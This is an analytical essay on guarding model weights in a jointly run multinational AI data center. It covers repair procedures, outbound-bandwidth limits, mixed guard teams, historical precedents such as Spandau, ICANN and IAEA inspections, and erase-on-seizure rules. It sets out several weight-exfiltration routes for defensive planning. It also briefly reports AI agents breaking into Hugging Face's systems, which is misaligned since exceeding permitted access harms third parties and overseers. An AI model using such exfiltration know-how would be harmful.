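At that rate, the building's 72,000 accelerators would have about 6,500 failures a year, or 18 a day, which is close to the earlier assumption that each accelerator needs a repair once in ten years. The estimate is rough because a restart may have fixed some of the faults Meta counted, broken fans, cables and power supplies would add others, and newer racks may be more or less reliable.

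The members don't have to open a rack for each failure. If the rack can bypass a dead accelerator, they can let several accumulate and replace them together:

| When technicians open a rack | Openings per day in the building | Average share of accelerators out of use |
|---|---|---|
| After each failure | 18 | close to 0 |
| Every three months | 11 | 1.1% |
| Every six months | 5.5 | 2.3% |
| Once a year | 2.7 | 4.5% |

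Opening each rack twice a year seems worthwhile, because it reduces the number of openings by more than two thirds and capacity by little more than 2 percent. Witnesses could also know the schedule weeks ahead, and any opening outside it would be suspicious. The schedule would be harder to keep if a single fault, such as a leaking coolant pipe, shut down a whole rack.

### Parts that go in and parts that come out

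The repair procedure should leave nothing in the rack worth stealing while it is open, and nothing in the technician's hands that the members have not checked:

1. The operators move the work to other racks. The rack then erases its keys and its copy of the weights.
2. Witnesses check the seals and compare them with the reference images before anyone removes them.
3. The technician replaces a whole server tray instead of working on individual chips. The witnesses pick the new tray at random from a jointly locked store.
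4. The witnesses photograph the inside and compare it with the reference photographs. They then close the rack and fit new seals.
5. The old tray goes into a sealed container, and its serial number goes into a record that every member signs.
6. The rack receives a new key only after the witnesses have confirmed all of this.

Choosing trays at random from the store limits what a corrupt supplier can do, because the supplier cannot know which tray will go where. The store has to be large enough for the choice to be meaningful. At the Llama 3 failure rate, three months of repairs would use about 1,600 accelerators. The SL5 standard recommends testing the security features of a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, and inspecting critical hardware with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. As with seals, though, a sample will probably miss a handful of doctored trays.

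Failed drives, memory and accelerators may still hold secrets, so the safest course is to shred them on site, in front of witnesses from more than one member, and let only the fragments out. The serial number records should then show that every part that came in is in a rack, in the store or listed in the shredder's log.

This rule is expensive because manufacturers commonly want a defective part back before they honor a warranty, and a shredded part cannot be returned. With 9 percent of accelerators failing each year, the members could lose up to that share of the accelerators' purchase price annually. Cankaya expects states to accept monitoring only if it costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. Shredding could use up most of the 10 percent limit in the first year. The members could save some of the money by having the manufacturer's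 engineers examine failed parts inside the building, although that would bring in more outsiders.

### What the building standards require

Three American documents from 2026 deal with securing AI data centers against states:

| | Building | Staff access | Outgoing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 standard (March) | Unbroken walls, floor and ceiling; no windows where avoidable; radio shielding; intrusion and motion sensors | At least two cleared people present at all times; escorts and activity logs for everyone else | A hardware limit on speed; larger transfers on encrypted physical media |
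| RAND (August) | Purpose-built and divided into separate parts | Restricted physical access | Devices that pass data in one direction only |
| NIST draft (July) | Outside its scope | Personnel outside its scope | Gateways that high-security sites can slow down |

The SL5 standard is the most detailed. The non-profit task force behind it wants protection against an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to a billion dollars. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) also includes states and sophisticated insiders among the threats to such sites.

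Some of the SL5 requirements carry over directly to a joint project. The rule that two people must always be present would work better with people from two member states, who are less likely to collude. The escort rule suits outside repair engineers. The standard also requires two authorized people to approve any sensitive operation on the weights. The four-of-five vote already exceeds this requirement for major decisions, but two-person approval would also be useful for daily administration.

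Its alarm response times are less reassuring. The American rules it builds on require guards to respond within 5 minutes where secrets are accessible in the open, and within 15 minutes where they are in locked containers. The weights in a running rack are closer to the first case. A 5-minute response may be too slow to prevent a 3-minute attack, but the intruder still has to leave the building with whatever he has taken, and the guards can close the exits.

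The standard also relies on the owner's honesty. The owner's chief security officer or site manager certifies that the facility meets the requirements, and the task force lists the value of such self-certification as an open question. In the worked example, self-certification would let the host approve its own building, so the other members would have to inspect the construction themselves before concrete covers the pipes and cables.

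RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes sites that only run finished models, with fixed software, few connections and little physical access. These limits would make the sites unsuitable for most commercial work, but RAND considers them buildable now with proven technology and recommends them for national security and emergency response. The limits would also suit a joint project well. If four members have to approve every change to the model, nobody needs to update the software at short notice, and a site that never retrains its model can do without most of the people and data traffic that retraining involves.

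The NIST draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort. A joint project could use it to plan networks and logging, but not physical custody.

### A slow line out of the building

If no drive can leave through the gate, a thief has to send the weights over a cable. The time this takes depends on the speed of the line:

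2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours

| Speed of the outgoing line | Time to copy all the weights | Share copied in 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | All |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 15% |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 0.015% |

The SL5 standard calls for hardware to enforce the limit on outbound data speed, so that it holds even if an attacker controls every computer inside. The standard does not specify the speed, because the right figure depends on the model's size and how long the defenders need to notice a leak. At one megabit per second, at most 300 megabytes could leak during a 40-minute failure of all other monitoring, a tiny fraction of a large model's weights.

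The 185 days are an upper estimate, because a thief could first compress the weights from two bytes each to half a byte, which usually degrades a model only moderately. The remaining 500 gigabytes would take 46 days to send at the same speed. The members would therefore need to limit the total volume of outgoing data over months as well as its speed, and compare that volume with what approved uses should have produced.

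A slow line also restricts legitimate use. A token of text is about four bytes, so one megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, that serves about 600 people at once, which is very few for a thousand racks. The SL5 standard suggests doing more of the work inside, for example by sending out only the model's final answer without its intermediate reasoning. A slow line is therefore reasonable for research problems that need a lot of computation and produce short results, but it would rule out a mass-market chatbot.

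A data diode, a one-way device of the kind RAND recommends, can ensure that the line for incoming questions carries nothing out. But the answers still need an outgoing line, and a thief can hide stolen data in them. The standard's encrypted physical media, meant for transfers that exceed the speed limit, are an even larger weakness, because a joint project that lets an encrypted drive through the gate has to trust whoever holds its key. The members would do better to require the full vote for each such drive and to have their own staff carry it.

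Random checks are much more effective against theft through the answers than against theft from a rack. Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to recompute outgoing data from the recorded inputs, so that hidden additions show up as a mismatch, though he asks his readers how much of the traffic could meet that standard in practice. Suppose that an answer has 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 bytes, and that the thief replaces all of it with stolen data. Copying the uncompressed weights would take

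2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 4,000 bytes = 500 million answers

If inspectors recomputed only one answer in a million, they would expect to check about 500 of the false ones. The thief could make each mismatch smaller by hiding less in each answer, but would then need more answers and more months to finish.

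## Multinational guards, witnesses and keyholders

Cameras, seals and exit scanners only help if people act on what the devices record. In a joint data center those people would come from several states, and the agreement has to settle what each of them may do:

| Role | Power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | Can stop a person, by force if necessary | Does not touch the machines |
| Witness | Can watch, and report to a home government | Cannot stop anyone |
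| Operator | Can repair machines and load software | Never works unwatched |
| Keyholder | Can withhold consent by refusing a key share | Has no hold over weights that are already decrypted |

States accept foreign witnesses more readily than foreign guards, because an armed guard uses a power that normally belongs to the host's police. But an interposer attack can take three minutes, and a witness who can only report to a foreign ministry won't stop it in time. The members could give each witness a button that erases the keys and weights in the nearest racks. A witness could then respond to a suspicious technician without using force, and a malicious or nervous witness who pressed the button needlessly would put a few racks out of service for a few hours.

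Reports are also useful only if a government is willing to act on them. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties. They observe that states tend not to demand challenge inspections, which target suspected violations, when the suspected state has a powerful patron. For an AI treaty, they want anomalies in the monitoring data to trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation. In the joint building, an unexplained opening recorded in a seal's signed log could automatically suspend the rack.

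### No one alone, and no one only with compatriots

The two-person rule requires at least two authorized people to be present whenever anyone can reach something sensitive. The American military's version for nuclear weapons also requires each of them to be able to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized step. At least one witness at every server repair must therefore know what the inside of that server should look like.

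In a joint project, two people from the same state may be following the same secret orders, so the multinational form of the two-person rule is that nobody is with the hardware alone or only with compatriots. The rule has to cover the racks, the parts store, the room with the camera recorders and the room with the key module. Doors that open only to two badges from different states could enforce part of it.

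Two people are the minimum. If one of them falls ill or needs the toilet, the other has to leave too, or the rule lapses for ten minutes. Two friendly members could also conspire against the other three. Adding a person of a third nationality helps with both problems.

### Vienna and Spandau

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France occupied Vienna from 1945 to 1955. Each had its own sector, and they ran the central district together. Armed military policemen from all four armies patrolled the city in one American vehicle, and people called them the "four in a jeep". They mainly dealt with Allied soldiers who got into trouble, because Austrian police handled most crime by Austrians.

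The joint patrols in Vienna outlasted the Berlin blockade and the Korean War. All four powers wanted order in the streets, and none gave up anything important by helping to keep it. But the patrols didn't prevent Soviet forces from abducting people in the city during the same years. A mixed patrol in a data center would probably deal well with burglars and with guards who misbehave. If a member state were behind an operation, the patrol could do little more than report it.

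Spandau Prison, in the British sector of Berlin, is a closer match because four powers guarded one building. From 1947 it held seven Nazi leaders convicted at Nuremberg. The powers took monthly turns supplying the armed soldiers outside. Inside, warders from different countries worked side by side, and the four directors had to agree on any important change.

The Soviet Union walked out of the joint administration of Berlin in 1948 and blockaded the western sectors, but it kept sending guards to the jointly run Spandau Prison until the last prisoner, Rudolf Hess, died in 1987. This is encouraging for joint control, because the arrangement survived a crisis that ended most of the institutions around it. The Soviet veto also kept Hess in prison for years after the Western powers were willing to release him, which shows how effectively a veto preserves the parties' original agreement.

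Spandau was much worse at keeping information in than at keeping prisoners in. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, smuggled out thousands of pages of notes and letters, chiefly with the help of a Dutch medical orderly, and later published books based on them. Eugene Bird, the American director, lost his post in the early 1970s after secretly working with Hess on a book. Sympathy or literary ambition seems to have been enough to cause these leaks, without a hostile intelligence service. Because weights are information, these leaks are more relevant to protecting them than Spandau's record of holding prisoners.

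The monthly rotation is also a poor model for a data center because one state supplied all the soldiers on the perimeter for a month at a time. A host guarding the perimeter alone for a month could carry out any number of drives, so the members should mix nationalities on every shift.

### One sentry beside the bomber

American nuclear weapons in Europe were kept on allied bases, but US law required Americans to keep custody of them. By 1960, allied fighter-bombers were waiting on alert with American bombs already attached and allied pilots nearby. Late that year, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. They found that custody could amount to one young American soldier with a rifle. Agnew asked a sentry what he would do if somebody jumped into an aircraft and tried to take off, and found that nobody had given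 the sentry instructions for that.

The sentry was officially a guard who could use force to keep the bomb under American control, but in practice he was only a witness, and perhaps not for long. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO Europe, persuaded by the committee's criticism and by a coded switch that Sandia, another weapons laboratory, had developed. These locks, called permissive action links, prevent a weapon from being armed until somebody enters the right code, and the United States kept the codes.

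The lock shifted final control of the bomb from the sentry to a distant keyholder. The guards stayed because a thief with enough time might get around the lock or take the bomb apart for its material. The lock gave the guards and their government time to respond.

This precedent applies only partly to weights. A bomb needs its code at the moment of use, so a stolen bomb is still locked. Encrypted weights on a stolen drive are likewise unusable without the key. But weights are decrypted in the memory of a running rack, and somebody who copies them from there can use them without a key and make more copies.

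### The internet's root key

The most routine example of multinational control over a key is civilian. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's address system, holds the key that authenticates the top level of that system. Since 2010, keyholders from several countries have met four times a year to use it, at a site in either Virginia or California. The key sits inside a hardware security module in a safe. A second safe holds locked boxes containing the smartcards that activate the module. Each site has seven volunteers who hold keys to the boxes, and at least three must take part.

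A ceremony runs roughly as follows:

1. ICANN staff, keyholders and witnesses enter a secure room and follow a published script.
2. Different employees open the two safes, so that no single employee can reach both the module and the cards.
3. The participants take the module and cards out of tamper-evident bags, after comparing each bag's serial number with the record from the previous ceremony.
4. The keyholders' cards activate the module, which signs the data the internet will need for about three months.
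5. The participants seal everything in new bags, record the numbers and return the bags to the safes.

ICANN films the whole event and streams it online. The keyholders cannot use force, so they depend on the building's alarms and guards and on the American police for protection against a break-in.

Two problems disrupted the arrangement in 2020. In February a safe's lock failed, which delayed the ceremony several days while a locksmith drilled the safe open. In April the pandemic stopped the keyholders from traveling. Several sent their box keys to ICANN's staff and followed the ceremony by video, and the staff produced enough signatures to last nine months instead of three so that they could skip later meetings if necessary.

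ICANN handled both problems openly, and nobody had much reason to suspect it. But each time, the people at the site could get to the cards without the keyholders in the room. Among rivals, a broken lock or a travel ban would be a good pretext for getting that access. The joint project's members should therefore keep their shares in their own countries, name deputies in advance, and refuse to lend a share to the site in an emergency, even if the model sits unused for a month.

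ICANN replaced the root key in 2018 as planned maintenance and could do so again after a theft, but the members could not disable a stolen copy of the weights. The ceremony would suit a joint project well for starting the model or replacing many keys at once, but it is far too slow for 2,000 rack openings a year.

### Sixty people for four posts

A post that somebody must fill around the clock takes more people than a newcomer might expect. A year has 8,760 hours. After leave, illness and training, one person works about 1,750 of them:

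8,760 ÷ 1,750 ≈ 5 people per post

Suppose that the building has four posts: the gate, the loading dock and parts store, the rack hall, and the room where staff watch the cameras and seals. With three nationalities at each, the members need

4 posts × 3 nationalities × 5 people = 60 people

The four members other than the host could each supply 15 people. Three people in the hall cannot watch a thousand racks at once, so they would mostly patrol, respond to alarms and accompany visitors.

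Repairs add surprisingly little. If technicians open each rack twice a year, and two extra witnesses spend an hour on each opening, the work comes to

1,000 racks × 2 openings × 2 witnesses × 1 hour = 4,000 hours a year

or a little over two full-time people. Fetching, briefing and waiting might double that.

Pay could be a bigger problem than the number of staff needed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who work on frontier AI earn $500,000 to $3 million. But a joint data center needs people who can recognize a strange circuit board more than people who can train a model, and server technicians earn much less. Even at $500,000 each, all 60 staff would cost $30 million a year. If accelerators cost $40,000 each, that is about 1 percent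 of the purchase price of the 72,000 accelerators in the building.

### Suborned guards

Suppose that an attacker has a 5 percent chance of suborning any one guard, by bribery, blackmail or conviction. If two guards are independent, the chance that both are corrupt is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 percent

Now add a 1 percent chance of a common cause that corrupts both at once. The same agency may have vetted them badly, or the host may be threatening the families of everyone who lives in its staff housing:

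0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0125, or 1.25 percent

The common cause multiplies the risk by five. A third guard reduces the risk only to about 1.01 percent. Halving the probability of the common cause, for example by recruiting and housing the guards separately, lowers the risk to 0.75 percent without an extra guard.

These figures are for one team, however, and the building has 60 people. At 5 percent each, three of them are corrupt on average, and the chance that all 60 are honest is only about 5 percent. If the members choose two witnesses at random for each of the 2,000 openings a year, and three of the 60 are corrupt, then both witnesses will be corrupt at

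2,000 × (3/60) × (2/59) ≈ 3.4 openings a year

With three witnesses, all three would be corrupt by chance about once in 17 years. The real risk from chance is lower, because they would also have to be working for the same side and know about each other. A third witness is cheap and greatly reduces this risk, but does very little against a common cause that corrupts all the witnesses together. Choosing the witnesses by lot just before each repair would keep conspirators from arranging the roster.

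After the September 11 attacks, American authorities hurried to put more security forces at nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that more forces could produce less security, for three reasons.

Guards may fail together, which he called common-mode error. Each new guard is also one more insider who may help the attackers. Social shirking occurs when people take less care because they think somebody else is responsible. Three witnesses at a repair, for example, may each assume that another checked the serial number. Overcompensation occurs when managers take more risks because they feel safer. Members proud of their 60 guards might let technicians open racks without erasing the keys first.

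*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. Simulating a generic system can show that such effects are possible, but not how large they are at a real site. Sagan's argument is a good reason to think about what each added person does, but not to leave a post with one guard.

Shirking is probably the easiest to reduce. One witness could watch the technician's hands, another could compare the tray with its reference photographs, and a third could check the seals and serial numbers. Each would sign a separate record before seeing the others'. The members could occasionally have a technician make a deliberate mistake to see which witnesses report it.

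### Who vets the guards

Johnston and colleagues criticized the IAEA's staff screening in 2005 and rejected the usual excuses for not checking backgrounds. Those excuses, which a joint project would also hear, are that escorts accompany the inspectors anyway, that managers already consider a candidate's reputation, that countries disagree about privacy, that some laws discourage checks, that checks are expensive, and that judging character is inexact. In their view, employers still need to know whether somebody with access to a sensitive site has a criminal record or serious debts.

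In a joint project, each state would probably vet its own people, since its agencies have the records, and would check for loyalty to itself. A trained intelligence officer whom the state had sent to copy the weights would pass easily. National vetting can help against bribery and blackmail, but it does almost nothing against a member state that cheats covertly. To guard against that, the members have to rely on mixed teams and exit searches.

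The members could agree on a minimum check and let each member object to another's candidates. But an unlimited right to object would let the host remove anyone good at the job. IAEA inspectors need the consent of the state they inspect, and in 2023 Iran withdrew its consent for several experienced inspectors. A joint project could allow each member a few objections a year and require a replacement to be on site before anyone leaves.

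Hosts have real grounds for suspicion. In 1999, American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for spying, as Iraq had long alleged. Apart from the weights, a guard posted to a frontier data center could learn about the host's chips, power grid and police procedures.

Legal immunity makes this worse. Johnston and colleagues considered diplomatic privileges appropriate for IAEA inspectors, but warned that they might attract people who wanted to exploit the status and the travel. At a data center, the obvious danger is that someone could carry data out in a diplomatic bag, which international law forbids the host to open and which could easily fit two terabytes of storage. The members could keep their staff immune from arrest so that the host cannot lock up an inconvenient witness. They could also require everyone to pass the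 same exit search and ban all bags from the secure area. If a search finds a drive, the joint guards would keep it, and the person's own government would have to recall or prosecute him.

Guards who stay for many years know the building well, but the host has longer to befriend or compromise them. The OPCW limits its inspectors to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame that limit for a loss of expertise. Johnston and colleagues think good treatment is probably the strongest protection against insiders, because disgruntled employees are more likely to steal or spy. Night shifts in a foreign data center are dull, so spending on decent housing and regular home leave would also improve security.

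A shared language matters most in an emergency, when every guard has to understand commands like "stop", "step away from the rack" and "close the gate" from every other guard without an interpreter. The members could agree on a short list of commands in one working language and drill the guards on them. They should also require that language in the secure area at all times, because two people from the same country could otherwise plan a theft aloud in front of a witness who doesn't understand them.

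The guards could work for their own governments or for a joint organization. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that 95 percent of the bilateral treaties in their data use the parties' own inspectors, while 47.4 percent of the multilateral ones use an institution's. They favor an institution for a worldwide AI treaty, partly because its findings are harder to dismiss as political. But five states sharing one building don't need a large secretariat. It might be best for a joint body to employ the guards, so that one commander can give orders, and for each government to employ its own witnesses, so that none has to trust someone else's report.

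### The evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 two American AI companies promised to accept something like resident witnesses. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these evaluators work inside the company, follow models through training, talk to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

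The two companies have carried this out differently. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes six people with company hardware, office space and internal tools. They may publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, METR can object publicly if it finds the redactions excessive. The team generally doesn't see the models' architecture, because Anthropic worries about leaks through evaluators who may also work for other companies. The team also keeps its work from its METR colleagues.

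On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that starts in early December and says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

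*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) reports that Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They can publish what OpenAI employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee outside an approved list. A researcher quoted there complains that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

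The critics are right that this falls short of the September promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects in particular to OpenAI's say over who joins the teams and whom they interview. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is considerably stronger, but Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for that work directly and already had a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

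In a joint data center, all these evaluators would count as witnesses. Their arrangements cover what they may see and publish, but don't give them a guard's power to stop a person or a keyholder's power to prevent a model from running. They study the behavior of models and companies and don't guard hardware. Their access depends on a contract in Anthropic's case and on goodwill in OpenAI's, and no government requires either company to let them stay.

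The negotiations are still useful evidence of what happens when the observed party sets the terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that in early October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over full reports. The talks also covered having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from serving at two companies at once. A host state would have similar worries about foreign witnesses, and far more power to insist on its conditions once the data center was running.

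Evaluators also depend on the company for much of their evidence. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. Reuters reports that the investigation was planned for two days but took six, over three visits, and that the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. A witness in the rack hall depends less on the company, because he can see for himself whether a cabinet is open.

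## When the host state turns against the agreement

Witnesses can see that a cabinet is open only while the host state lets them into the data hall. A host that is cheating covertly wants them to stay, because sending them home would expose the cheating, but a host that openly seizes the building will remove them.

Fear of discovery may deter covert cheating, but a host that sends in soldiers has already decided to accept the consequences. The other members can threaten a heavier penalty or make sure the soldiers cannot take anything useful.

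### The race to the racks

The members win the race if

time to decide + time to erase < warning time + time to reach a rack + time to open it

All the figures here are assumptions for the worked example. Soldiers need four minutes to get from the gate to the nearest rack and three minutes to start reading its contents. Three minutes is the shortest published estimate for an interposer attack, and reading a large model out of a GPU would probably take longer. Erasing takes a second. The decision to erase could come from:

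- a vote of the other four capitals, which takes an hour;
- a witness with a button, who needs one minute after the alarm;
- an automatic rule, under which all racks erase their contents two minutes after the staff in the hall stop sending "all OK" codes. The codes travel to the other capitals and back, so cutting the line has the same effect.

| How the seizure starts | Time until soldiers can read a rack | Vote | Button | Automatic rule |
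|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host gives a day's notice | over 24 hours | in time | in time | in time |
| Guards spot a convoy 10 minutes away | 17 minutes | too late | in time | in time |
| Soldiers storm the gate without warning | 7 minutes | too late | in time | in time |
| Armed men already in the hall overpower the witnesses | 3 minutes | too late | nobody can press it | in time |

If the soldiers have to come through the gate, the outcome depends on whether someone presses the button, and every locked door gives more time to do so. If the attack starts inside the hall, only the automatic rule is fast enough, with a minute to spare. The host could still defeat the rule by forcing a captured witness to keep sending codes. Each witness should therefore have a duress code that looks normal to the captor but lets the racks erase the weights.

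If no order to erase gets through, the last defense is the enclosure on each rack. An enclosure that defeats 99 percent of attacks is excellent against a thief with one night. But soldiers who hold the building and keep the power on can try again on the next rack, and all 1,000 racks contain the same weights. If the attempts are independent, their chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996

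Even if the enclosures defeat 99.9 percent of attacks, a host that makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Alarms in several racks at once should therefore erase the weights in all the other racks, although a cooling failure might then set off enough alarms to erase all the weights in the building.

Copying two terabytes to a portable drive at 2 gigabytes per second takes about 17 minutes, and carrying the drive to the gate might take another five. An army that controls the site doesn't need to hurry, but this delay matters if a small team, or one faction in a coup, raids the building and may soon lose it again. Guards could still trap the drive inside if they close the exits in time.

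The erasure has to be nearly instantaneous because people are bad at destroying secrets under pressure. In 2001, the crew of an American surveillance plane that made an emergency landing on China's Hainan island had about 40 minutes to destroy the secret material on board. They used an axe and hot coffee, but some of the material survived.

After a successful erasure, the host would have encrypted drives, its own key share, and 72,000 accelerators worth about $2.9 billion at $40,000 each. The hardware alone might tempt it. The other members could restart the model elsewhere from an encrypted copy kept abroad, but all four would have to agree.

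### When the host calls it sabotage

The host may see the same erasure as foreigners destroying its property. It helped pay for the model, and its hospitals and ministries may depend on the system. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If a witness misread a fire drill and the weights were erased as a result, few governments would forgive the loss of even a fifth of that sum.

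The automatic rule is the most likely to cause such an accident. A line abroad that fails 0.1 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and every outage longer than two minutes would empty all the racks. Two lines that fail independently would be down at the same time for only about half a minute a year, but an earthquake or a cyberattack could hit both together.

A very sensitive rule could also provoke the seizure it is meant to defeat. In a crisis, a host that fears the others are about to erase the model has a reason to seize it first, preferably using people already in the data hall.

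Both dangers are much smaller if encrypted copies survive in the host state and at least one other country, because recovering from a false alarm then takes only a day's work and a vote to restart. The members could also let one witness erase the racks in front of him but require witnesses of two nationalities to erase every rack in the building. That protects the host from a single hostile or panicky foreigner but slows the response when there may be only seconds to act.

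### North Korea in 2002 and 2009

The closest precedents for a host turning against its monitors come from nuclear agreements. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, and the IAEA monitored them with seals, cameras and resident inspectors. On December 12, 2002, North Korea asked the agency to remove the seals and cameras, and threatened to remove them itself if the agency was slow. The IAEA proposed a meeting of experts, but North Korea replied that the freeze was not the agency's concern.

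The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) describes how North Korea removed the agency's seals and ordered its inspectors to leave. By December 21, North Korean staff had cut most of the seals at the reactor. The next day they cut all the seals at the pond, which held more than 8,000 spent fuel rods, and by December 24 they had moved on to the reprocessing plant. On December 27, North Korea ordered the inspectors out, and the last two were due to leave on December 31.

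The IAEA later said the staff had covered the cameras and turned them to the wall. About a hundred North Koreans watched the equipment come down. The inspectors took home the cut seals and the recordings from 15 cameras, so the agency had good evidence of what happened until it lost sight of the fuel.

Detection worked almost perfectly. The inspectors reported the first cuts on December 21, and the head of the agency protested at once. But his next step was an emergency board meeting on January 6, and the step after that, according to the IAEA's *News Update on North Korea, 30 December 2002* (2002), was a referral to the Security Council. Experts quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2002) thought North Korea could extract weapons-grade plutonium from the rods within weeks. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

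Inspectors returned in 2007, and the second expulsion was faster. On April 13, 2009, the Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch (UN News, *UN nuclear inspectors leave DPR Korea*, 2009), and North Korea ended all cooperation the next day. The inspectors removed the seals and switched off the cameras themselves on April 15, then left on April 16 (IAEA, 2009). According to the Christian Science Monitor's *International nuclear inspectors leave North Korea* (2009), it was the third time since 1992 that this had happened at the reactor. North Korea tested its second nuclear device that May.

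In the worked example, even one day's notice, let alone nine, would be enough time for a vote to erase the weights. The inspectors at Yongbyon had no comparable option, because nobody can erase spent fuel. But North Korea had little reason to act without warning, since its plutonium was still in the rods and needed weeks of processing. A host that wants the weights would have more reason to do so, because it would know that notice gives the others time to destroy them.

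### Iran since 2021

Iran reduced international monitoring of its nuclear program in steps. In February 2021 it stopped carrying out its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal. It left the deal's cameras running for a time but withheld the recordings. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticized it over undeclared nuclear material, Iran took down 27 cameras. The agency knew at once which cameras were gone, but it could no longer tell how many centrifuges Iran was making.

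The larger break came with the war of June 2025. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, and the United States joined on June 22. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). On July 2, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

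In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for resuming inspections. By November the agency had carried out 11, none at a bombed site. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the war began. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of such material within a month, but by November its inspectors had not seen the stockpile for five months.

Another war began on February 28, 2026. In June, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026), but they did not reach the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported on November 19 that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Ten days later, Iran's nuclear chief said that the agency could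 not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, the first such referral in 20 years. Indian Defense News' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Presses Iran For Immediate Access To Nuclear Sites* (2026) calls the referral more political than practical, because Russia and China are likely to veto new sanctions. A joint AI project that leaves punishment to the Security Council would face the same problem whenever a member with a veto supported the host.

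The bombing of Iran's enrichment plants had mixed results, even judged only as enforcement. It destroyed or badly damaged the three plants known to be operating, but Iran has not accounted for the enriched uranium and now cites the attacks as a reason to keep inspectors out. Bombing a seized data center would work even less well, because destroying the racks would not retrieve a copy of the weights that had already left the site.

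Monitoring can also stop without any decision by the host, as it did in Iran, where inspectors left because other states were bombing the country. The agreement should require guards to erase the racks before they evacuate a joint data center, even if the host has done nothing wrong.

### Gold under three locks

States have long kept valuables in each other's territory. The Minneapolis Fed's *The World's Goldkeeper* (1991) describes the vault of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which then held about a quarter of the world's official gold reserves, nearly all of it foreign. A padlock, two combination locks and an auditor's seal secured each of the 122 compartments. Staff from three divisions (auditing, vault services and protection) had to be present whenever anyone, even the bank's president, went in. No one person knew all the vault's combinations.

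This procedure works very well against a thief or a dishonest employee. But all three divisions work for one bank, which has to obey American law, and the foreign owners hold none of the locks. In 2021, after the Taliban took Kabul, the United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank kept at the New York Fed, without having to force open a compartment.

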